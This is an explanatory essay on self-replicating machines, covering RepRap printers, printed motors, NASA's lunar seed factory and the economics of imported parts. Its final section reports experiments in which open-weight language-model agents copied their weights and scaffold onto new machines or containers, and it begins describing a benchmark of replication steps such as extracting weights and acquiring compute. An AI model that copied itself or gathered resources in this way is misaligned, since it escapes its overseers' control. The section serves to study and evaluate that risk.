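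Adding a manufacturing process can let a printer make more of its own parts, up to a point. Goudswaard and colleagues describe a series of student projects at the University of Bristol that combined printing with milling, in which a spinning cutter removes material. The last machine, Bertha, could cut its large frame pieces from fibreboard. It could make 73% of its own parts by count, against 38% for the Mendel the students started from. But the students had to buy the milling tool, and a cutter needs a much stiffer frame than a printing nozzle does. Goudswaard and colleagues point out that each new function lets a machine make more kinds of part but also adds to the parts it must make to copy itself.

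### What a printer would have to add

A 3D printer makes shapes from a supplied description and feedstock. A self-replicator also has to obtain its material, make every kind of part it contains, assemble and test the copy, and pass on the ability to do all this again. RepRap's designers, Jones and colleagues, call it an "assisted" self-replicating machine, meaning one that needs people or something else to step in. They say that nobody has yet built an artificial machine that copies itself from raw materials without help.

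The RepRap team suggests that an owner could grow the feedstock. Polylactic acid, one of the plastics RepRap prints, comes from plant starch, so someone with a small crop could in principle make it at home. The difficult step is drying the lactic acid until it contains less than one part in 10 million of water, which the team did by heating it for half an hour while passing dry nitrogen over it. Making the plastic at home would close part of the material gap for the owner, but the printer itself would not grow or refine anything.

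Assembly is a larger gap. Ellery notes that the printer would need a wrist or hand with several motors to assemble its own parts, and a way to move around if it had to find raw materials. Bertha can automatically remove finished prints, clamp the next workpiece and switch tools, which replaces a little human labour, but it still does not assemble another Bertha.

Testing is easier to overlook. Some commenters on Hackaday's article expected small flaws in each printer to build up over the generations, as in a photocopy of a photocopy. Others replied that every printer works from the original file and that its owner calibrates it before use. Jones and colleagues agree that errors need not accumulate, because the design includes screws for adjusting a new machine until it is as accurate as its parent. However, a person has to turn the screws, and the measurements come from digital callipers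 that the printer cannot make. One commenter proposed testing this by printing a Snappy from a Snappy through five generations and looking at the result.

A RepRap's copy can also print, as the belt tensioner showed in 2008, but it doesn't get its description from its parent. Von Neumann's machine gave its offspring a copy of the tape, while a RepRap owner downloads the design files and runs them from a separate computer. These files are the least troublesome of RepRap's outside inputs because anyone can copy them.

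### Printed motors and circuits

Sells thought that changes to Darwin's design could raise the share of printed parts to 67% in the near future, and that three new tool heads, for resin, conductive alloy and flexible plastic, could later raise it to 94%. He did not expect the printer to make motors, conductive cable, heating elements or some of the electronics until the far future.

Printers have since come closer to making one of those items, the electric motor. Cañada, Bigelow and Velásquez-García (2026) report in *Fully 3D-Printed electric motor manufactured via multi-modal, multi-material extrusion* that they printed all the critical components of one. According to MIT News' *3D printing platform rapidly produces complex electric machines*, their printer switches between four extrusion tools and made the motor within hours from five materials, including conductive and magnetic ones. The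 only step left after printing was to magnetise the hard magnets.

The printed motor is an advance on plastic brackets and weakens any claim that printers can only make passive shapes, but it does not yet supply what RepRap lacks. TechSpot explains that the motor is linear, so it produces motion in a straight line and does not spin a shaft. It could not simply replace the motors in a Snappy, which turn gears and threaded rods. The researchers did not demonstrate a printer that runs on motors it has printed, and a printer with four extrusion tools is harder to copy than a printer with one. Ellery's group has worked on printable motors for building machines on the Moon.

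According to the RepRap project's home page on RepRapWiki, the team has already shown in experiments that RepRap can make electric circuitry, meaning the conducting paths that join components but not the chips.

### People as partners

Bowyer and his colleagues do not regard human help as a defect. Jones and colleagues base their whole design on Samuel Butler's comparison with the clover and the bumblebee. They argue that almost every living species depends on others, so a machine meant for the Earth has no reason to be self-sufficient. The printer makes the parts because machines can work accurately for hours, which people cannot. People assemble the parts because they are dexterous, while machines perform poorly at tasks that a small child finds easy. In return, people get a machine that can also make things they want, much as the bee gets nectar from the clover.

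By the same argument, charging for the designs would lead to fewer copies of the machine, so the team released everything for free under a licence that lets anyone copy it and requires anyone who shares an improved version to share its design too. They expected RepRap to evolve through people choosing which changes to keep, as the Labrador evolved from the wolf.

If people count as legitimate partners in the copying, the replicator is a printer together with its owner and the industries that supply motors, chips and filament. By that standard RepRap has reproduced very successfully, and in 2017 Goudswaard and colleagues cited an estimate of hundreds of thousands of machines. But the same reasoning applies to any tool that people use to make more tools of the same kind. Sells says critics of RepRap often ask how it differs from a lathe. The best answer is that it makes a greater variety of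 shapes and requires less skill from its owner, which is a difference of degree.

With people as partners in the copying, RepRaps multiply only as fast as people want to build them, and people may prefer a printer that copies less of itself. Hackaday reported that self-replication "fell by the wayside" around 2011, as companies turned to the printers that would earn the most profit. Snappy's figures show why. Its owner spends about $292 and more than 160 hours of printing, while one Hackaday reader pointed out that complete kits for other printers sold in Europe for €350. Another said that aluminium or plywood makes a better and cheaper frame.

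Partial copying is still used where it suits a manufacturer. Prusa, which makes 3D printers, runs 500 of them around the clock to produce parts for new ones. The company says this lets it change a design faster than it could with injection moulding.

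## Making the missing parts from raw materials

A RepRap owner buys motors, circuit boards and filament, but a machine without suppliers would have to make them from materials it dug up. The most detailed designs for such a machine are for the Moon, where transport from Earth costs so much that designers have good reason to account for every imported kilogram.

### From a motor back to the soil

An electric motor shows how quickly the parts list grows. Its wire coils need an insulating coat to stop current leaking between the turns. Most plastics are based on carbon, which is scarce on the Moon. Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, therefore chose silicone, a plastic with a backbone of silicon and oxygen. His recipe for making it has five stages.

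1. Heat lunar soil to 700°C to release trapped gases, then cool them until methane and water separate out.
2. React the methane with steam over a nickel catalyst, at 850°C and about 40 times the Earth's atmospheric pressure, to get carbon monoxide and hydrogen.
3. Combine these over alumina at 250°C and even higher pressure to make methanol.
4. React the methanol with hydrogen chloride at 350°C to make chloromethane.
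5. React the chloromethane with silicon at 370°C, using a copper catalyst, and treat the product with water to form silicone.

The last stage regenerates the hydrogen chloride. Chlorine is also scarce on the Moon, so Ellery would bring salt from Earth and recycle the chlorine. He counts the need for imported salt as a safeguard, because the machines could not multiply without it.

Each stage needs a sealed vessel, a heater and instruments, and the high-pressure stages also need pumps. Pumps have motors, which need insulated wire. The first machine can arrive with working pumps, so this circular dependency does not make copying impossible. But a machine that makes its own motors must also be able to build a chemical plant and obtain nickel for the plant's catalyst. Ellery expects to find nickel in the buried remains of iron-rich asteroids, so the machine also needs a drill.

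Whether such a list ever ends depends on how many new items each part adds. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a NASA summer study, give the condition. Suppose a design starts with N kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, m further kinds that are not yet on the list. Each of those requires m more, and so on:

total = N + Nm + Nm² + … = N ÷ (1 − m), if m is less than 1

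A design with 1,000 kinds of part grows to 2,000 kinds if m is 0.5, 10,000 if m is 0.9, and 100,000 if m is 0.99. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends. Designers can lower m by using the same few materials and components wherever possible.

The list must be finite, because the world's industries together make all the machines they use, although people do much of the work. Freitas and Gilbreath also report a more formal argument by the engineers von Tiesenhausen and Darbro. All existing machines contain a finite number of parts, and those parts require a finite number of operations, so a finite set of machines can make them. The argument is correct, but a finite list could still be as long as the inventory of world industry. Freitas and Zachary (1981) acknowledged that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

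### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group at the University of Santa Clara in California designed a factory that would land on the Moon as a "seed", make useful goods and build copies of itself. The team wanted to avoid sending construction workers every time a factory wore out or used up the local minerals. According to a journal summary of the study, also called *Advanced automation for space missions*, the group assessed what NASA would have to develop to make such missions feasible by the end of the century.

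The team gave the seed a trial mass of 100 tonnes to make the problem concrete. That is very roughly what four Apollo missions could carry to the Moon. A much smaller seed would have been difficult because some equipment does not shrink well. The smallest practical plant for extracting elements with acid weighs about a tonne, and the seed needs two.

In the design, mining robots strip soil from a circular pit around the factory. The chemical sector separates the minerals with an electric field and treats them with hydrofluoric acid to extract metals and other elements. The fabrication sector casts parts in metal or molten basalt, a volcanic rock, and finishes the most precise ones with a laser. Robots directed by a central computer assemble the parts. The team estimated the weight of a seed that could produce 100 tonnes of its own components in a year.

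| Subsystem | Job | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | Radio stations that help robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melting soil into floor slabs with focused sunlight | 12 |
| Mining robots | Digging, hauling and levelling soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Extracting elements and making reagents | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication | Making parts | 0.1–20.4 |
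| Assembly: fixed robots, warehouse and vehicles | Storing, moving and joining parts | 2.1–3.2 |
| Assembly: mobile assembly and repair robots | Installing and mending machines | 4 |
| Central computer | Controlling the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supplying electricity | 22 |
| Total | | 63–146 |

Almost all the uncertainty is in the chemical and fabrication sectors, which have to turn soil into parts. The high estimate for fabrication is about 150 times the low one. The team called its figures crude estimates and described the design as a proof of principle.

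The team estimated that the seed would need 272 billion bits of memory, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card. But making the card requires a chip plant, which is one of the hardest things to include in a seed.

### What the closure estimate covers

The study's numerical estimate of closure concerns chemical elements. For each element, the team calculated an extraction ratio, the mass of soil that the factory must process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of new factory:

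extraction ratio = element's share of the factory ÷ (its share of the soil × fraction recovered)

The team assumed that processing recovers 93% of each element. Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil in the lunar maria, the Moon's dark plains, so a factory that was 10% aluminium would need about 1.6 kg of soil per kilogram of factory. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so a factory that was 1% copper would need about 750 kg. The same soil can yield several elements in turn, so the total depends on whichever element requires the most soil.

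By this calculation, the team's 18-element design needed 45 kg of soil per kilogram of factory, or 4,500 tonnes for a 100-tonne copy. A factory that used 84 elements in the proportions American industry consumed in the 1970s would need 2,984 kg per kilogram, about 66 times as much. In both cases, 14 kg of soil or less would supply more than 90% of each kilogram of factory, and most of the soil would be dug for the rest.

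The team concluded that it might be cheaper to accept 90–95% closure and import the other 5–10% as vitamins. Candidates included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Freitas and Gilbreath also cite a range of 90–96%, but it comes from earlier studies of non-replicating space factories.

These percentages do not mean that the factory can make 90% of its parts. Soil may supply all the iron for a ball bearing, but the factory still needs a machine to grind the balls. To establish closure of parts, a designer would have to list every component, down to the washers, and check that the factory could make each one in sufficient numbers and fast enough. Freitas and Gilbreath set out a procedure in which the designer fills each gap with another machine, then looks for the gaps the new machine creates. They considered it workable in theory but cumbersome.

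Accounts also differ on what the factory would import. Ellery (2018), in *The Machine to End All Machines*, wrote that under the study's plan, motors and electronics would come from Earth. In Freitas and Gilbreath's main description, however, the fabrication sector makes electronics parts on site. The team thought complete closure was achievable in principle but considered imports more economical in the near term.

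To test the idea on Earth first, the team proposed a programme of four phases.

- In Phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, copies its program into the new robot and switches it on. The copy then has to do the same.
- In Phase B, the robot receives extra parts and also assembles useful products.
- In Phase C, it receives only industrial feedstock, such as metal bars and sheets. The system must now make every part, including the parts of the machines that make parts.
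- In Phase D, it receives only soil, ores and minerals.

The Cornell robot, which stacked ready-made cubes, belongs roughly to Phase A. RepRap achieves some of Phase C by making its plastic parts from filament. The team expected Phase C to be much harder than the first two phases, and Phase D to be the hardest.

### Ellery's printed motor

Ellery's programme starts with the motor, one of the most important missing parts. In 2016 he called it the linchpin of self-replication, because lathes, drills, pumps, rock crushers, rovers and the printer itself all depend on motors. He argued that a printer that could make a complete motor system, with its sensors and controls, could make almost any machine. This is persuasive for machines that move things, but less so for furnaces and chemical reactors, which also need materials that withstand heat and corrosion.

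His group's first motor used wires of Nitinol, a nickel-titanium alloy that contracts when heated. Pairs of wires pulled in opposite directions on a cam, which turned their pull into rotation. The group printed the plastic parts, but their coarse layers caused too much friction.

A second version, made of aluminium and steel, did rotate and produced excellent torque, or turning force, but the wires had to heat and cool in each cycle, which limited the motor to about one turn per second. Cooling would take longer on the Moon, where there is no air to carry heat away. The wires also shortened by only 4%, so the motor needed long wires. The group considered a third design that used quartz "fingers", which move when a voltage is applied, but rejected it because quartz is too brittle.

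Ellery's group then turned to a conventional direct-current motor. Its core is a stack of thin steel layers separated by insulation. The insulation blocks eddy currents, which are circulating currents that a changing magnetic field drives through solid metal, wasting energy as heat. The group made the steel layers with a laser metal printer, but setting it up was expensive, so they printed the core as one piece, with struts joining the layers. Ellery expected eddy currents to flow through the struts. Someone still had to wind the wire and assemble the motor.

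By 2018, Ellery's group had printed a rotor, the part that spins, from plastic filled with magnetic steel powder. They had also made flat coils by photolithography, which uses light to lay out a pattern, so nobody had to wind wire. The printed stator, the stationary magnet around the rotor, could not turn the rotor. Even with 900 turns of wire, its field was only 3 gauss, about six times the Earth's. Ellery wrote that 3D printing of motors had "almost been demonstrated".

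The rotor's plastic was plant-based polylactic acid, so the prototype did not test the silicone Ellery planned to make on the Moon. In *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, Ellery (2020) continued to treat printed motors as the key to a self-replicating machine. In 2026, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a linear motor that came closer to being completely printed, but its printer also used prepared feedstock.

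### Computing with vacuum tubes

Motors need controllers, and a factory without operators needs computers. In 2016 Ellery ruled out making modern chips within a self-replicating system. He put the cost of a chip factory at about $10 billion and noted that it uses about 30 physical and chemical processes, which require large stocks of reagents. Without a chip factory he also had to give up high-efficiency solar cells, so he proposed generating electricity from focused sunlight at about 10% efficiency.

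Ellery chose vacuum tubes for the electronics. In these, a heated electrode releases electrons inside a sealed bulb, and the voltage on another electrode controls their flow, so the tube can amplify or switch a signal. His tubes would need mainly glass, tungsten, nickel and kovar, an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt. An electron gun works in a similar way, so the same technology could also produce the beam that melts metal in a 3D printer, which keeps the parts list short. Tubes can also last a long time. Ellery cites one in a BBC transmitter that ran for 232,592 hours, more than 26 years.

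Rather than build a conventional computer from tubes, he would print analogue circuits that imitate neurons. Each circuit multiplies its inputs (x) by fixed weights (w), adds the results and applies a function f to the total:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

To run a different program, the factory would print a different circuit. His group built a two-neuron circuit and used it to steer a small desktop robot around obstacles, showing that a very simple analogue circuit can control a robot. The test did not show that a printer can make the circuit, and in 2018 the group had yet to print a vacuum tube.

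This choice greatly reduces computing power. Colossus, the wartime code-breaking computer that Ellery gives as a precedent, had 2,400 tubes. A leading AI chip now has about 200 billion transistors, which also act as switches. If each tube used one watt, 200 billion tubes would need 200 gigawatts, while the NASA seed's nominal 1.7-megawatt supply could run 1.7 million tubes.

Ellery replies that neural circuits need far less hardware than conventional computers as tasks become more complex. That may be true for avoiding obstacles, but large AI models have billions of weights, and a fixed analogue circuit needs at least one physical component for each weight. A printer that made one component per second would take more than 300 years to make 10 billion of them.

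### How close "within reach" was

Ellery concluded in 2016 that self-replicating machines were "within reach". He saw no fundamental obstacles, though he warned that organising a complete factory would be as hard as making its components. By then his group had built a slow metal motor, a steel core with a known flaw and a two-neuron controller. They had not yet printed even the simple circuits of resistors, capacitors and coils that he proposed. He left dust out of the analysis and did not address in detail how to automate the factory.

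Two years later he described a mobile factory of about 10 tonnes, with mining tools, a smelter, printers and robot arms. He called his group's existing small rover "a very modest step" towards it. The prototypes were evidence that some important components might be printable, but none made parts for a copy of itself, and none linked mining, refining, fabrication and assembly. The claim that the whole machine was within reach was therefore a forecast, and it depended partly on someone funding the remaining development.

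### What modern chips require

The AI systems that people now want to use to control robots run on chips, so a self-replicating machine that depends on such a system has to either make its own chips or import them.

Chipmaking starts with quartz. Manufacturers heat it with carbon to obtain silicon that is about 98–99% pure, then convert the silicon into a chlorine compound, distil it and turn it back into solid silicon. This leaves impurities of less than about one atom in a billion. This purity matters because chipmakers control how silicon conducts by adding tiny amounts of other elements, and stray atoms interfere with this. Manufacturers then grow the silicon into a single crystal and slice it into wafers. Purification uses carbon and chlorine, both scarce on the Moon, and later stages need extremely clean water, gases and solvents.

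Lithography puts the circuit on the wafer. The chipmaker coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material called resist, projects a pattern onto it, and uses the developed pattern as a guide for removing or adding material. An advanced chip needs dozens of patterned layers and many hundreds of steps, which take around three months. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet light (a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres). The lithography machine produces this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine has to guide it through a vacuum with extremely smooth mirrors.

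The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that commercial chip plants use. It gets the mirrors from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany, and each of those companies has its own specialised suppliers. Japanese companies make most of the advanced resist. A leading chip plant now costs about $20 billion, roughly twice Ellery's figure, not including the industries that make its tools, wafers and chemicals. The tools contain computers, so a plant needs existing chips to make new ones.

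### Three ways round the chip problem

A designer can import chips, manage with cruder computing, or leave chipmaking to later generations of the factory.

Importing chips is the most practical choice for now, because they already exist and weigh very little. Even in NASA's 1980 seed design, the central computer weighed only 2.2 tonnes. But the machines can multiply only as fast as someone supplies the chips.

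A variation, suggested by Freitas and Gilbreath, is to keep most of the computing on Earth and control the factory by radio. Each robot would still need some electronics, and a signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back. Ellery objected that people could not closely supervise a rapidly growing population of machines. AI systems on Earth might be able to, but their decisions would still be an outside input.

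Cruder computers could use simple microchips instead of vacuum tubes. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had about 2,300 transistors, nearly as many as Colossus had tubes. Its smallest features were about 10 micrometres wide, so making it took much simpler equipment than today's chips do, although it still required pure silicon and lithography.

Computers of that period could run a good deal of machinery. Freitas and Zachary describe a system at Ingersoll-Rand in which one IBM computer controlled six machine tools that could make about 500 different parts. It still needed three operators and a supervisor on each 12-hour shift. Without such people, a factory that relied on simple computers would need very orderly surroundings, and Ellery proposes controlling the environment to reduce surprises.

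The third approach starts with imported chips and adds industries as the factory grows. Early generations might make metal structures, later ones motors and wire, then coarse chips and eventually finer ones. Industry on Earth took about half a century to get from the Intel 4004 to today's chips, with a vast workforce and customers who paid for each advance. A lunar factory could reuse much of that knowledge, but someone would have to adapt the designs to lunar materials, and every new industry would add machines that the factory would also have to copy.

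During this build-up, the factory would grow without making complete copies of itself. It would achieve full closure only when it could reproduce all of its equipment, including the chip plant, and by then it would be far larger than the original seed. A single extreme ultraviolet lithography machine weighs about 150 tonnes, 1.5 times as much as NASA's entire factory.

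## What imported parts do to growth and cost

A lunar factory that makes everything except its chips needs a new set of imported chips for every copy. These imports are small compared with the first factory, but they grow as fast as the number of factories.

### The population formula

Ellery gives a formula for how fast self-replicating machines multiply. If every machine makes x offspring in each generation and then carries on working, the population after n generations is

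population = (x + 1)ⁿ

The x is the number of new machines each machine makes, and the 1 is the parent. With one offspring per machine, a single machine becomes 1,024 after 10 generations. With two offspring each, it becomes 2,187 after seven generations and 1,594,323 after 13.

*Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* (Ellery, 2017) assumes that a generation takes six months, so 13 generations would take six and a half years. It predicts more than 2 million machines because it adds together the populations of all 13 generations, which counts surviving machines repeatedly. This error matters little, since one more generation would make up the difference. The formula also has no term for imports, which is a more serious problem.

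### What 1% adds up to

Let f be the fraction of each copy's mass that comes from Earth. If a seed of mass M doubles n times, then

total imports = f × M × (2ⁿ − 1)

These figures are illustrative, not Ellery's. A 1-tonne seed that doubles 20 times adds about 1.05 million tonnes of machinery. If f is 1%, about 10,500 tonnes of that has to be imported. The first doubling needs only 10 kg of imports and the tenth about 5 tonnes, but the twentieth needs more than 5,200 tonnes, about half of all the imports.

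Suppose rockets can deliver 10 tonnes of parts a year and the factory can double its mass every six months. It keeps doubling for four and a half years, until it reaches 512 tonnes. After that, the imported parts are enough for only 1,000 tonnes of new machinery a year, however many machines the factory has. It would take more than 1,000 years to pass a million tonnes, compared with 10 years for a factory that needed no imports.

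Ellery describes self-replication as an "exponentiator" of matter rather than a "mere multiplier". A machine that imports a fixed fraction f of each copy is only a multiplier once deliveries limit its growth, because each imported tonne yields 1/f tonnes of machinery, or 100 tonnes if f is 1%. That is excellent for building a factory of a particular size, but it does not support forecasts of unlimited growth.

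A financial example in the 1980 NASA study shows the difference. Freitas and Gilbreath imagine investors who pay for one factory, let it grow a thousandfold over 20 years, and only then start selling its products. They calculate the further time needed to recover the investment as

repayment time in years = (1 + I)²⁰ ÷ 1,000α

where I is the annual rate of inflation or interest, and α is the value of the original factory's yearly output divided by its cost. If the factory can produce its own value in a year (α = 1) and the rate is 10%, the investors get their money back in about two days of production.

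The calculation treats the thousandfold growth as free. If each copy imported 5–10% of its mass, the range the NASA team considered, the growth would require imports weighing 50 to 100 times as much as the original factory. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (Metzger, 2016) says the 100-tonne design assumed only 80% closure, which would raise the imports to about 200 times the original mass. The example also assumes that demand does not change, although Freitas and Gilbreath warn that prices would fall if such a factory flooded a market.

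### A floor under the cost

Ellery makes a similar calculation for transport. He takes a launch cost of $20,000 per kilogram to low Earth orbit and assumes that delivery to the Moon costs 100 times as much, or $2 million per kilogram. A 1-tonne seed would therefore cost $2 billion to deliver. Spread over 1,000 machines, that is $2,000 per kilogram. It falls to $20 with 100,000 machines and $2 with a million.

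Imports add a cost that does not shrink as the population grows. If P is the delivery price per kilogram and N is the number of machines, including the seed, then

average delivery cost per kilogram = P × [f + (1 − f) ÷ N]

As N grows, the seed's share of the cost, (1 − f) ÷ N, approaches zero, but f stays the same. The table applies this formula to Ellery's delivery price.

| Imported share of each copy | Average cost per kg, 1,000 machines | Average cost per kg, 1 million machines |
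|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $2 |
| One part in a million | $2,002 | $4 |
| 0.01% | $2,200 | $202 |
| 1% | $21,980 | $20,002 |
| 10% | $201,800 | $200,002 |

With 1% imports, the average cost cannot fall below $20,000 per kilogram, however many generations run. To get close to $2 per kilogram, imports must be well below one part in a million, which is one gram for a 1-tonne machine.

This is a problem for Ellery's own design, which depends on imported salt. Even with recycling, every new factory needs a starting supply. If that supply were only 100 grams per tonne of factory, the average cost could not fall below $200 per kilogram.

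The cost floor depends on the delivery price, and Ellery's price is an assumption. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, use $10,000 per kilogram to low Earth orbit and estimate that landing one kilogram near the lunar poles requires launching four. Counting only the launch to orbit, that is $40,000 per landed kilogram, so importing 1% of a factory's mass would cost $400 per kilogram of factory. Ellery argues that self-replication would reduce costs by far more than the roughly 90% that people expected from better launch vehicles. This is true if closure is complete. If a factory depends on imports, a 90% cut in the delivery price also lowers its cost floor by 90%, so cheaper rockets still matter.

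Imports also weaken Ellery's business case. Investors discount future income, valuing it less than income today. At 10% a year, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 39 cents now. Ellery argues that exponential growth outpaces this discount, and a population that triples every six months would. But if deliveries limit the factory to adding the same tonnage each year, the discount eventually outpaces growth, and income from the distant future adds almost nothing to the investment's value. Ellery estimated that a prototype would take six years and cost $12–15 million, but reported that his group had failed to attract investors because the work was too far from the market.

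### Starting with a factory that cannot copy itself

Metzger and colleagues agree that imports would become unaffordable. In their model, the mass launched from Earth grows exponentially if the lunar industry never makes its own electronics, and chips alone eventually cost too much to send. But a seed that could make chips from the start would be too heavy to launch. They therefore propose landing a small set of machines that cannot copy itself, then using it to build up a complete industry over several generations.

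The first machines are advanced but can make only simple things, so the second generation is cruder. Metzger and colleagues compare this second generation to the machinery of the 1700s. Later generations progress to modern equipment, using designs and hard-to-make parts from Earth.

| Generation | What it adds on the Moon | What still comes from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics and solar cells | Complete machines |
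| 2.0 | More output of the same materials | Boxes of electronics, complete robots |
| 2.5 | Plastics, rubber, some chemicals and simple electronic components | Boxes of electronics, complete robots |
| 3.0 | Circuit cards and the structural parts of robots | Chips, and the robots' cameras, computers, motors and sensors |
| 4.0 | Large chemical and metal plants, and lithography machines | About 5% of electronics, including chips |
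| 5.0 | Chips, and robots for export to the asteroid belt | About 1% of electronics |
| 6.0 | Everything else it needs | Nothing |

The first set weighs about 7.7 tonnes. It contains a 2-tonne power system, five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar cell maker, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people control from Earth. The set uses about 64 kilowatts and turns 20 kg of soil an hour into 4 kg of parts. Metzger and colleagues multiply the mass of second-generation machines by 2.5 because poor alloys require thicker parts.

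"Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization" models two main cases. In the slower one, people land 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years and end up with 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 robots. In the faster one, they land 41 tonnes and end up with as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. Metzger later restated the second result as 42 tonnes growing to 100,000 tonnes, but in the original paper 100,000 is the number of robots.

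The two cases differ only in that the slower one runs the printers at half their average rate. This makes the final industry about 250 times smaller, because the loss compounds over the generations. The slower rate also reduces imports, because the factory stays at around 100 tonnes until it can make everything itself, and only then starts to grow exponentially. Completing the set of industries before multiplying it therefore keeps imports low.

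However, the model does not show that a lunar factory can complete that set. Metzger and colleagues set targets for the share of electronics made on the Moon (90%, 95%, 99% and finally 100%), and they rely on future robots being able to build lithography machines. The result shows how little mass people might need to land if each generation meets its target. If a generation misses its target, Metzger and colleagues suggest slowing the growth to keep it affordable.

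They also did not assess the cost of developing the technology or of paying people to operate the robots from Earth. They estimated that launching enough to land 12 tonnes would cost about $0.5 billion, but this covers only the trip to low Earth orbit. Metzger later used the International Space Station's cost per tonne to make what he called a very crude estimate of $17–60 billion for the hardware. He expected the true figure to be far lower, because factory machines need not meet the standards for carrying people. Even so, the launch estimate is a poor guide to the cost of the whole programme.

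### Failures, power and the slowest process

Ellery's formula assumes that every machine keeps working. If a fraction d of the machines breaks down for good in each generation, after making its offspring, the formula becomes

population = (1 + x − d)ⁿ

With one offspring each and 20% failures, 10 generations produce about 357 machines instead of 1,024. If every machine wears out after one generation, d is 1 and the population is only xⁿ. Machines that make one offspring each would then only replace themselves. With two offspring each, there would be 8,192 machines after 13 generations instead of 1.6 million. Metzger and colleagues allow for wear by retiring most equipment after it has built the next generation, but they keep the robots and solar cells.

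A single breakdown can also stop a whole site. Metzger points out that robots were not yet good enough to diagnose and repair one another, so work might halt until a replacement arrived from Earth. Replacements could fail in the same way, perhaps several times, before engineers found the cause. He warns that without people on the Moon to make repairs, the earlier model may be "far too simplistic". He therefore prefers to build the industry beside a crewed outpost, and cites an estimate of $88 billion for the outpost.

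The power supply has to grow too. Each copy of the NASA seed would need its own 22-tonne solar canopy. Growth also depends on the hours of sunlight. Metzger and colleagues assume that machines on high ground near a lunar pole could run 70% of the time, compared with 40% closer to the equator. Moving from 70% to 40% shrinks the final industry by more than a factor of 10, because production falls by a factor of 1.75 in each generation, which compounds to a factor of about 16 over five generations.

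A factory can double only as fast as its slowest process allows. Freitas and Zachary specify that the chemical, fabrication and assembly sectors of NASA's factory must all grow at the same relative rate. Freitas and Gilbreath cite another proposed factory that could make its own mass in metal products in under six days. But if making the motors for a copy took two years, the factory would double only every two years, and there would be 32 factories after a decade. If the motors took one year, there would be 1,024.

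In the lunar model, printing is the main bottleneck. Metzger and colleagues assume that each printer makes 0.5 kg of parts an hour, but commercial machines at the time made only 0.10–0.15 kg. At the commercial rate, a generation could take as long as 10 years. Adding printers helps only up to a point, because the factory has to copy the printers too. A 300 kg printer that makes 0.1 kg an hour and runs 70% of the time needs nearly six months to print its own mass. Metzger and colleagues give about three months, which fits their smaller, 169 kg printer. They suggest printing moulds and casting most parts in metal, which they expect would raise output to 1 kg an hour.

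Assembly could become the next bottleneck. If robots assemble machines three times as fast as the model assumes, people need to land only about 12 tonnes of equipment, even with the printers at full speed. If the robots are three times slower, the factory needs more of them in its early generations, when they still come from Earth, and the total rises to about 83 tonnes. People could instead land no more equipment than planned and wait another six to eight years.

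## Whether AI software has copied itself

Any program can copy files, and computer worms have spread by copying themselves from one machine to another for decades. The stronger claim about AI is that a system can obtain another machine, move its weights and scaffold there, start them running, and leave a copy that can repeat the process.

A language model cannot copy itself on its own. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model normally cannot read its own weights. But if its scaffold can access the folder that holds them, the system can copy the folder and start a second instance.

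Some agents could spread without copying the model they run on. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that would send requests to a company's model over the internet. The company could stop every copy by cutting off access. A system that also copies the model's weights does not have this weakness, so most tests use open-weight models, which anyone can download.

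### Copying onto a machine that is already open

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University claimed the first success in getting AI models to copy themselves. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion. They gave each model a scaffold that could run commands and instructed it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". Qwen made a working copy in nine of its ten trials, and Llama in five of ten.

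The copy ran on the same computer as the original, an isolated server with eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large AI models. The team says that compressed versions of the models had earlier copied themselves between two computers on a local network, but the success rates come from the single server. Neither model refused the task. In some failed trials, Llama started a dummy program in place of its model. In another, the system shut down the program running its own model.

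The team also instructed each system to tell its copy to replicate. Both models managed this at least once, but the message that reached the copy contained no instruction to pass it on, so the chain stopped after two rounds.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 systems and made it harder by requiring the copy to run in a separate container, a sealed-off environment that behaves much like another computer. The system had to sign in to a service that allocated the container, move its files there, install the software it needed, and start both the model and the scaffold. The team deliberately left some of the necessary software off the list of requirements. A trial succeeded if both programs were running in the new container and the copy responded to a greeting.

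Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves at least once in ten trials. The best two, built on Mistral Large and a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5, succeeded seven times. A 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5, small enough to run on a mid-range PC, succeeded three times. With only ten trials, seven successes are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%. Models with higher scores on a general test of ability tended to copy themselves more often (a correlation of 0.69), which suggests that the skill improves without special training.

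The main objection is that the systems could obtain a machine easily, because the instruction included the sign-in details and the container came with a GPU. A copy's response to a greeting also shows that it runs, but not that it can make another copy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the 2025 experiments as "weakly plausible" evidence of autonomous replication, partly because they do not cover the whole process.

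### Testing the steps separately

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) covers more of the process but tests it in pieces. It has 20 families of tasks in four areas:

- Obtaining weights means extracting a model's weights from a controlled environment.
- Obtaining resources means acquiring the money or computing power to run new copies.
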